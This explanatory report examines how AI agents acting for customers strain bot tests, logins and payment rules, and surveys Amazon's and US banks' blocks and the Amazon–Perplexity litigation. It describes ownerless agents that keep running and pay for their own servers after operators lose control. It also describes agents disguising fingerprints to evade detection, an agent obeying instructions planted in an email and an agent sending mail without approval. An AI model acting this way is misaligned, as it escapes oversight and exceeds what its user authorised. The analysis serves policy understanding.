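# AI agents as ordinary web users: what happens to account controls that assume a human

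## What do account controls assume about who is using the account?

An account control is any check that a service makes before it lets someone open, enter or use an account, such as a bot test, login, identity check or payment check. Website owners built these controls when nearly every legitimate customer was a person, and software that filled in forms by itself often belonged to a spammer or a thief. They therefore came to treat signs of automation as signs of abuse, a premise called the human-only assumption in this report.

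AI agents make it less safe to assume that a human is using an account. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes an agent as software in which a language model interprets instructions and chooses actions from what it observes. An older bot only repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A customer can tell an agent to book a flight, and the agent will open the airline's site, log in and pay. This is a delegated agent because it acts on a task given by a user, who may be a person or an organisation. Whoever runs the software is its operator. Xu and Li observe that web services increasingly accept such agents as legitimate users. The worry is that once sites get used to them, an agent that nobody owns could pass as a customer's assistant.

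### One account, from sign-up to payment

A customer might open an account with an online bank, log in a week later, and use the bank's card to buy shoes from a web shop.

The sign-up form comes with a bot test. The older kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters or street photographs. Its inventors wanted a task that is easy for people and hard for computers. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that these puzzles are no longer hard for computers, because generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning broke the picture ones. Roy, a Google engineer, gives the same reason for his company's move away from puzzles in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (2026), writing that attackers' software can now find the traffic lights in a photograph.

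The newer kind of bot test runs in the background and gives each visit a score. On the scale in Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a guide from a company that filters traffic for websites, 1 means almost certainly automated and 99 almost certainly human. Several detectors feed the score:

- A set of fixed rules compares the request with a database of known malicious fingerprints, a fingerprint being the combination of technical details that a browser or program gives away. A confident match scores 1.
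- A machine-learning model produces most of the scores from 2 to 99. It takes in the request's headers, the course of the session and signals from the browser, and estimates the probability that the client is human.
- A small script in the page looks for headless browsers, which run under software control with no visible window.
- An optional detector learns what normal traffic looks like on the particular site and picks out whatever departs from it.

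Cloudflare labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores of 30 or above "likely human". The site's owner then writes a rule that blocks, challenges or admits visitors by score. Google's system is similar but has an extra layer. Roy describes fast models that assess the current visit and slower ones that analyse behaviour over many sessions, and says the company uses the slower models' results to train the fast ones.

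The machine-learning model estimates the probability that the visitor is human, not the probability that the visitor is honest or a customer. If it worked perfectly, it would give a very low score to an agent buying shoes for a real and solvent person.

Next the bank has to establish who the customer is in law. Bankers call this step KYC, for "know your customer". The US rules appear in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that American bank examiners work from. Before opening an account the bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number such as a taxpayer number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, though it need not confirm every item. The customer has to be a person, and a company or a trust can count as one. There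 is even a line on agents, in the old sense of one person who acts for another: if an agent opens the account on someone's behalf, FFIEC has the bank identify the someone. Nothing in this turns on whose fingers did the typing. (Most web shops skip the step altogether.)

When the customer logs in a week later, the bank checks that the visitor controls something it earlier tied to the account, such as a password, a one-time code or a cryptographic key. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), limits guessing in its current digital identity guidelines. Unless a stricter rule applies, a service must disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. NIST chose the number by weighing the chance of a lucky guess against the nuisance of locking out a forgetful customer. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a one in ten thousand chance of success. The limit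 does not affect a machine that already has the right password.

When the customer finally pays for the shoes, the law determines who bears the loss if something goes wrong. If a thief used the card, federal law typically caps the customer's liability at $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, provided the customer gives the bank adequate notice, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). These caps apply only to unauthorised payments. A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, where "apparent" means roughly that the cardholder let it look as though they had given permission. According to another law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), that standard arguably covers an AI agent that went beyond its instructions. The customer can still dispute goods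 that never came as agreed, and Goodwin adds that in practice the shop, rather than the bank, then takes the loss.

The rules for debit cards and bank transfers rest on a statute that Congress passed in 1978, before the web existed. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body for American retail banks, reports that the statute's application to agents' payments is uncertain. According to the payment processor Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, a payment is either authorised by the customer or not, and no framework yet covers an agent that buys the wrong thing.

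### Automation as a cheap warning sign

Only the bot test directly checks whether the user is human. KYC requires a legal person, the login requires a secret, and the payment rules require authority. But services also attach bot tests to these other controls, so the human-only assumption extends to them as well.

The table of enrolment threats in NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* begins with automated attempts, in which an attacker uses scripts to open accounts in bulk, and the first remedies it lists include bot detection. At login, Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* advises scoring visitors on every page where they enter credentials. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes the successor to Google's reCAPTCHA bot test, which combines risk signals from registration through login to checkout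 and so has a clear use for shops that pay for disputed orders.

Account controls rely heavily on evidence of automation partly because it is easy to collect. It arrives with the first request, long before anyone has to check a passport. It was also informative because, as Xu and Li explain, each thing a person does on a website takes time and attention, whereas a script can repeat it thousands of times with almost no effort. Large-scale abuse therefore tends to be automated. Akamai, another company that filters web traffic, describes the resulting division between "good" bots, such as search engines' crawlers, which identify themselves, and "bad" or "unverified" bots, which include programs that try stolen passwords in bulk. According to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), bots account for 53% of web traffic, and financial services suffered 46% of account-takeover incidents. Imperva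 sells protection against bots, so its counts deserve some caution, but they help explain why banks are wary of automation.

The inference fails for a delegated agent. An accurate bot test will flag the agent because it is automated, but its user is a real customer who wants the shoes and gave it valid credentials. Akamai concedes that some legitimate agent traffic may land in the "bad" group because there is no better way to identify it.

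Suppose that 1,000 automated visits reach a bank's login page in an hour and 5 of them come from customers' own agents. A rule that blocks all automated visits shuts out 5 customers, which the bank can tolerate. If 300 of the visits come from customers' agents, the same rule shuts out 300 customers. The detector still recognises software as well as before, but the rule is wrong to treat all software as abuse.

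### Authentication, authorisation, accountability

When a person uses their own account, three questions have the same answer, so services could treat them as one. Authentication establishes who or what is using the account, authorisation determines what they may do, and accountability determines who answers for it afterwards. For example, a woman who logs in to buy shoes is the account holder, decides on the purchase and gets the bill.

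Many agents currently operate a browser as if they were the user, and the site cannot tell the difference. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. Authentication succeeds, but the record shows only the user, so if the agent orders forty of an item, nobody can tell from the record whether the user or the agent chose that number. The paper proposes delegation instead, in which the service receives an access token (a small data record that stands in for a password) naming both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines delegation more fully, as an arrangement that lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions needed for the specific action.

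Those permissions come from the user and are separate from the website's permission. A customer may authorise an agent to log in to a bank that forbids agents. Like Amazon, several large US banks tightened their restrictions in autumn 2026. Here, "authorised agent" means an agent that does only what its user allowed, even if the website forbids it.

### Four kinds of agent

A **declared** agent identifies itself to the website as an agent. Cloudflare's Signed agents programme, which Xu and Li cite, recognises agents that attach a cryptographic signature to their requests.

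An **undeclared but authorised** agent does what its user wants without disclosing that it is an agent. Such agents are apparently common in offices. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, says employees connect agents to their mailboxes in five minutes without telling anyone. Because the agent runs on the employee's credentials, he says, its activity appears in the logs as that of a very busy employee. Ahmed distinguishes agents that merely fail to announce themselves from agents that disguise their browser to look like a regular visitor. Both count as undeclared here.

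A **rogue agent with an owner** acts outside what its user or operator authorised, but somebody is still responsible for it. In Worldpay's example, someone asks an agent to buy something inexpensive and it buys something expensive. The term also covers a more serious case from the analyst firm Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over*, in which an attacker hijacks an agent that sites had come to trust.

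An **ownerless** agent is a rogue agent that no person or organisation controls or is responsible for. For example, an agent might keep running on a rented server after its operator has lost control of it, and pay the rent from an account it opened itself.

These labels describe different properties, so more than one can apply to the same agent. A declared agent may go rogue while its signature stays valid. Ownership matters most here, but a website cannot observe it in a request.

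### The argument in four premises

The worry about ownerless agents can now take a form that evidence can bear on.

1. Websites admit delegated agents as legitimate users.
2. In admitting them, websites relax their default block on automation.
3. An ownerless agent can pass the relaxed test.
4. The old block was a barrier that mattered, so relaxing it makes an ownerless agent's life materially easier.

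The argument needs all four.

What sites do at the sign-up form, the login page and the checkout is better evidence for the first premise than statements about where the market is heading. Letting an agent read a product page is a much smaller concession than letting it open an account. Forrester finds that the market has moved from blocking bots to enabling trusted automated traffic, and Akamai predicts that blocking every AI bot will be unsustainable, but Akamai sells an alternative to blocking.

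The second premise could mean two things. A site might create separate access for agents it recognises and keep its existing rules for all other software, or it might become more tolerant of automation in general. Google's product allows the first. Zhen describes rules that admit or block by risk score, type of automation and agent identity, plus a QR-code challenge that requires a human when an agent looks suspicious. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* is closer to the second, reporting that activity that once looked anomalous now passes for expected behaviour. The best evidence would be a comparison of how one site treats undeclared agents before and after it starts to admit declared ones.

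Whether an ownerless agent can pass a relaxed test depends on what the test measures. Xu and Li built a challenge meant to admit agents and keep simple scripts out. The service fills a story template with random facts, asks a question about the story, and checks the answer against one it computed directly from the facts. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right. A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part, and an ownerless agent has a language model too. A test that requires a key registered to a company, or a card in somebody's name, would be harder for it to pass. The agent could also avoid the entrance for declared agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that not every browsing agent identifies itself. An ownerless agent might resemble the undeclared agents that real customers send. Trials of each kind of check, using agents with no cooperative person behind them,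 would provide direct evidence.

The fourth premise is about what would have happened if the bot test had not been relaxed. Assessing it requires knowing how often agents passed the old tests, what resources they needed to do so, and whether the bot test or a later demand for identity or money stopped them. *FP-Agent* notes that browsing agents can use their language models to solve CAPTCHAs. The more often they succeed, the more plausible it is that an ownerless agent could pass a relaxed test, but the less plausible it is that the original test was stopping it.

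## How far have shops, banks and other websites let AI agents in?

Websites are much more willing to let AI agents read pages than take actions. Shops mostly let software view their pages, but Amazon and several of the largest American banks stop outside agents from using customers' accounts. Traffic figures can overstate how much access agents have, because few of them count only agents.

### What the traffic figures count

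Most counts combine three kinds of software. Crawlers copy pages in bulk, for a search index or to train a model. Fetchers collect a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Acting agents, which log in, fill in forms and buy things, are the ones that run into account controls.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people in internet traffic, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. His comparison and Imperva's 53% figure both count bots of every sort, including search crawlers as well as shopping agents.

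Akamai counted only AI bots in a July 2026 report. According to Maynard, a senior director for security strategy at the company, 47.9% of the AI bot traffic on Akamai's network between July and December 2025 was in commerce. The figure doesn't measure what share of a shop's visitors are AI bots, or what share are agents shopping for someone. The period also ended about eight months before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents.

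Akamai also found that commerce firms monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without acting on it and allowed about three-quarters of the rest without restriction. Their rules therefore restricted at most about 2.5% of AI bot activity. Maynard concludes that most businesses were watching AI traffic rather than governing it, though Akamai has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for controlling such traffic. The figures are good evidence that shops tolerated AI bots on their sites, but they don't show that shops that let crawlers read their catalogues had also agreed to let agents pay.

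Cloudflare now uses finer categories. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* separates search and training crawlers from "Agent" bots, which act for a person, usually in real time. The "Agent" category still includes both bots that fetch pages and agents that operate a browser, though Cloudflare labels checkout actions separately.

A more useful count would cover logins and sign-ups. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a tool that shows websites which login and sign-up requests come from recognised AI assistants, and for which accounts. Requests from assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise appear as ordinary traffic, so the tool's count is a minimum. Many shops have less information than this. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic.

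The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Meta's agent about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports. But buying through agents is still rare, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Most customers use them to research a product, then decide for themselves what to buy.

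### How Muse, Instinct and Dots reach a website

Meta launched an AI agent called Muse on 8 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The customer sends Muse a request as though texting a friend. Muse works on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that serves only that customer and has its own browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that the customer's passwords are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the customer before buying anything and can pay with a single-use card number.

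Muse reaches some businesses through a connector, an agreed link between the agent and the company's own systems. For all others, it opens the website in its browser and works with whatever is on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*, Muse launched with dozens of partners and the whole catalogue of Shopify, which runs online shops for other firms, and Meta is adding Walmart, Best Buy and others. Shopify enrols stores in its AI shopping channels by default, so some merchants may have let agents in without much thought.

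Muse does not identify itself on the browser route, and Meta tells customers that Muse's browsing will appear as their own activity. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* points out that Meta disclosed this in an engineering post on launch day but left it out of the consumer announcement. Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, claims in *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* that Muse also alters its browser fingerprint and suppresses the flags most detectors use to recognise automation. Fingerprint labels Muse a "bad" bot for this reason alone, but acknowledges that the label is not evidence of malice.

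Instinct also doesn't identify itself to websites as an AI agent. It is a text-message concierge that the American company Spear Street Technology opened to invited users earlier in 2026, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. Maynard describes Instinct as operating a permanent cloud desktop with the customer's stored credentials, including email and payment details. Under its terms, it acts as the customer's agent for binding transactions. One early tester planted instructions in an email, and Instinct followed them. Another found that it had sent an email without approval.

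OpenAI launched an agent, Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot has a computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud, and it identifies itself when it browses from there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells website owners that the cloud browser signs its requests under Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards by which an automated client signs each request with a key that the website can check. Cloudflare shows the traffic to its customers as "dots, OpenAI". OpenAI's instructions are a better authority on this than Search Engine Journal, which reported that OpenAI had published no signature for Dots' browser.

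If a website blocks the cloud browser, OpenAI suggests that the customer ask the Dot to try using the customer's own computer instead. Maynard notes that the Dot then visits the website without a signature. An agent that was blocked when it declared itself may therefore soon return undeclared. OpenAI's suggestion seems inconsistent with its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which acknowledges that each website decides whether to allow the cloud browser.

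OpenAI's agents could not log in to websites through its cloud browser until 25 August 2026, when OpenAI added a sign-in form, according to Notebookcheck. The customer types the password into the form, the model does not receive it, and the session stays open for later tasks. OpenAI designed the browser to request confirmation before a payment or booking. Customers must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*.

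These approvals protect the customer, but they happen in Meta's or OpenAI's app. The shop receives the order and has no standard way to learn what the customer approved.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its store on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the launch, though customers can still shop there themselves. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant, according to GeekWire's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store after the block saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

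Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* gives Amazon's three reasons for shutting out Meta's Muse: Meta had not asked permission, Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. In response to the last point, Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords, but also that Meta keeps them in secure storage on the customer's machine in Meta's cloud. The two companies therefore largely agree on the facts, but Amazon objects to another company holding its customers' passwords at all, while Meta defends how it holds them.

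The dispute also has a commercial side, since Amazon has shopping agents of its own, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Amazon says this service identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is roughly what it asked of Meta. Bishop sees the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon had earlier acted against the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, and that dispute reached the courts.

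Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out, and the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of customers who use them. Maynard cites a TechCrunch list of other sites that users say have turned agents away, including eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines. Some of these companies may have made no decision about agents. Maynard explains that ordinary bot controls sometimes detect automated buying and treat it like any other bot activity.

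### The banks' restrictions

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase confirmed that it was already blocking outside AI agents from operating retail customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts the same day that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The block began before that day, though some accounts give 13 October as its start.

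A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank does not let third parties get customers' credentials and log in on their behalf, because it is not safe. This policy is broader than Dimon's remark about rogue agents, since it also covers an authorised agent that does exactly what the customer asked. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through open banking, in which the customer lets an approved company fetch account data over a connection the bank controls. They cannot send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for allowing it.

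Five other large firms took positions on AI agents over the following weeks. The table draws on a legal round-up by the National Law Review and two news reports, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

| Date in 2026 | Firm | What it restricts | What it allows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
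| 14 October (interview) | Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Payments that a human authorises, under arrangements it is developing with AI companies | IBTimes UK |
| 16 October | Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Muse, that try to move clients' money | Controlled connections for reading information, still in development | National Law Review |
| 16 October | Citigroup | Third-party agents that log in to accounts or transact on its platforms | Limited read-only data through certain open banking providers | National Law Review |
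| 22 October (press reports) | Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | No exception reported | Gulf News |
| 24 November (new terms) | Wells Fargo | Nothing outright, though it may limit or end an agent's access | Agents, at the customer's own risk | National Law Review |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said he wanted to keep control over authentication and the customer's experience. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America argued for keeping a human involved when money leaves an account. Banks also worry more generally, according to Gulf News, that an agent could buy something or transfer funds without the customer fully understanding or approving it. Passwords make this hard to control, according to the National Law Review, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own.

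The banks also stand to lose money if agents work well. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move the balance into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Banks rely on these cheap deposits to fund their lending, and the National Law Review cites one estimate that they could lose $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more.

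Either reason could explain a ban on agents moving money, so the ban alone doesn't show which mattered more. The ban doesn't fully protect deposits, because an agent that can read a balance can still advise its user to move the money by hand.

There is little evidence of harm so far. On 22 October Axios reported that banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts, that some appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked, and that some had contacted call centres. Gulf News, which relayed the Axios report and a Reuters report from the same day, found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not seen rogue agents on its systems. A banking source told Reuters that activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder chose to share the login details.

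Schwab was the only firm to give a number, and it was small. Wurster said that Schwab blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, so the figure is a better guide to how many it catches than to how many are made.

In many of the cases that Axios described, the customer had shared their password. If one of those agents overstepped its instructions, it had gone rogue but still had an owner. The reports include no example of an ownerless agent in a bank account, but they suggest that a bank can have trouble telling whether anyone asked an agent to do what it is doing.

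### The precedent of account aggregators

Banks faced a similar dispute over automated access in the 2010s, when companies such as Plaid, Yodlee and Mint offered to gather a customer's accounts in one place. Banks provided no interface for this, so the aggregators asked customers for their banking passwords and used scripts to log in as them and copy the data from the screen. Maynard thinks today's agents are repeating this early phase, and expects customer demand to push banks from resistance towards standard protocols again.

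The old dispute produced agreed interfaces, and Plaid now supplies the read-only connection that JPMorgan permits. But it is still undecided whether banks may charge for data and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share data with a customer's authorised third parties through such interfaces, and barring them from charging for it. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August the bureau sent a revised proposal for review within the government. JPMorgan had already moved to charge aggregators for access.

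Agents are meant to act on accounts, which the aggregators mostly did not do. Schwab plans to let agents retrieve balances and do research, but not move money. Its connections would use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab would impose that limit through the permissions it grants. Maynard points out that a rule of "read but don't pay" does not cover actions such as changing an address or redeeming a reward, which are neither reading nor paying.

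Meta has begun to build its own way for agents to access accounts with businesses' agreement. On 9 October 2026, less than three weeks after Amazon's block, Meta's partner Sierra, which makes customer-service AI, published a post about the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Under this standard, an agent identifies itself to the business, and the customer chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or do both. PYMNTS reports that in a live demonstration Muse used Poppy to contact the AI agent of Rocket, a mortgage lender, and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments. OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners, but joining does not commit them to letting agents into their customers' accounts.

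If agents follow the aggregators' path, their access will probably become more restricted as it becomes official. Any software that has a shared password can use it to log in, whereas an approved connection to the account usually goes through a company that the bank knows.

### Which defaults have changed

Browsing is what websites most readily let agents do. Akamai's figures suggest that commerce sites already tolerated AI bots in late 2025, though the figures cover only half a year and so can't establish whether tolerance had grown. Some defaults have since become stricter. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks "Agent" bots by default on pages with advertisements if the website is new to its network. It also stopped automatically allowing "Verified" bots, whose operators have shown that they represent themselves honestly. Whether these bots get in now depends on the website's choice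 for each category. By default, Cloudflare still blocks the other bots it detects.

Websites have opened login and payment to agents much less. Agents that reach these steps with the website's consent tend to use a connector or come in under a rule written for a named agent. OpenAI's agent, for example, signs its requests, and OpenAI's instructions explain how websites can let them through. A site behind Akamai has to create a category for the signed traffic and set it to "allow", while the owner of a site hosted on Vercel need do nothing, because Vercel verifies the requests itself. OpenAI also encourages websites that use the bot-protection firm HUMAN to let verified traffic through sign-in and checkout. Because these exceptions apply to requests that carry OpenAI's signature, a website can grant one without relaxing its rules for other software.

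The first premise, that websites admit delegated agents as legitimate users, holds for reading pages and for some purchases but largely fails at the big banks. The second premise, that websites relax their default block on automation to let these agents in, has weaker support. The old bot tests are evidently still switched on, and they stop some shoppers' agents at checkout.

Pressure on those tests is likely to grow. OpenAI launched Dots in September and has since extended it from the costlier Pro plan to Plus subscribers, including those in Europe, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Dots can now use passwords from password managers such as 1Password, and American Plus subscribers can let it buy things through a ChatGPT wallet.

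Undeclared agents are harder for a shop to let in. A shop that wants Muse's customers but has no connector has no cryptographic signature to check, so it would have to exempt whatever pattern of headers, browser details and behaviour Muse tends to produce. Maynard warns that anything able to imitate the pattern well enough is also exempt. An ownerless agent could benefit from such a rule, but it could use a rule tied to OpenAI's key only if it were running inside OpenAI's own browser.

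## Can a website lawfully exclude an agent that its customer has authorised?

In the United States, a website can generally turn away an agent even if the customer has given it full permission. It is less clear whether the website can get a court to stop the company that makes the agent. Amazon tried this against the AI company Perplexity under a law against computer hacking, but in August 2026 an appeals court decided that Amazon would probably fail. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on agents that act for users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

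A shop can block only the agents it recognises. A court order would bind an agent's maker even if the shop could not tell the agent from other traffic, so it would be especially useful against an agent that does not identify itself.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own computer. It has an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how it works on Amazon's site:

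1. The customer tells the Assistant what to find, and the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore determine the clicks, but only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the clearest account of this design came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, with Mozilla and others.

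Browsers usually send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software asking for the page. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. The Assistant had its users' permission, but Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later brought it back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

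### "Whoever intentionally accesses"

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

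On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August three of the court's judges vacated the order.

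Chesney had focused on authorisation. The appeals judges did not decide that question, because they found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, so the Assistant could not be what accessed Amazon's computers. But the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies, so the judges also considered whether Perplexity had entered the computers itself or used the Assistant to enter them. They found that Perplexity had not entered directly, because its servers never connected to Amazon's. They also found that the user had entered with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not mean Perplexity had entered too.

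The finding about who used the Assistant is the most debatable part. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers play an active role when they direct the Assistant inside a customer's account. The lack of a direct connection between those servers and Amazon doesn't fully answer that argument. A hacker who sends commands through somebody else's infected laptop doesn't connect to the victim directly either, but we would still blame the hacker, not the laptop's owner. With Comet, however, the laptop's owner asked for the shopping. That request matters at least as much as the route the data took, although the judges relied heavily on the route.

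They did so partly to distinguish an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable. The court compared it to someone who has a friend's permission to open the friend's safe-deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out despite the friend's permission. This is close to Chesney's reasoning about Amazon. But the 2016 court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and Power Ventures' systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

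The other comparison was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which a federal trial court in California decided in 2022. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the court found that the extension was not accessing Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than collect data, but in both cases the company's own servers did not contact the website's.

The appeals judges also worried that if Perplexity's conduct were hacking, customers who used the Assistant might have committed a crime by helping it. The same statutory wording applies to both civil suits and criminal prosecutions, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, noted that Congress had not designed the 1986 Act for AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026). The Californian claim failed for much the same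 reason as the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but its statute still applies only to a person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

The judges also did not think Amazon had shown enough harm to justify an injunction. Cooley reports that they found its evidence weak because it consisted of claims that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them either.

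*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They assessed only Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and left open whether it could win on other grounds, such as tort. They did not have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website objects, because their ruling went no further than the question of "access".

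### What happened to the case afterwards

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" in an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

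Amazon has returned to the trial court with an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This could matter because the ruling relied on what those servers do.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. That would be consistent with the appeals ruling, because an employee is a person and can access a computer. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The case therefore continues,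 although Perplexity has so far prevailed on the injunction.

### Who gets to choose the customer's software?

Amazon argues that it should control access to customer accounts because they are on its computers and contain customers' private information. It alleged that Comet sent some of that information to Perplexity's servers. In its petition, Amazon complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

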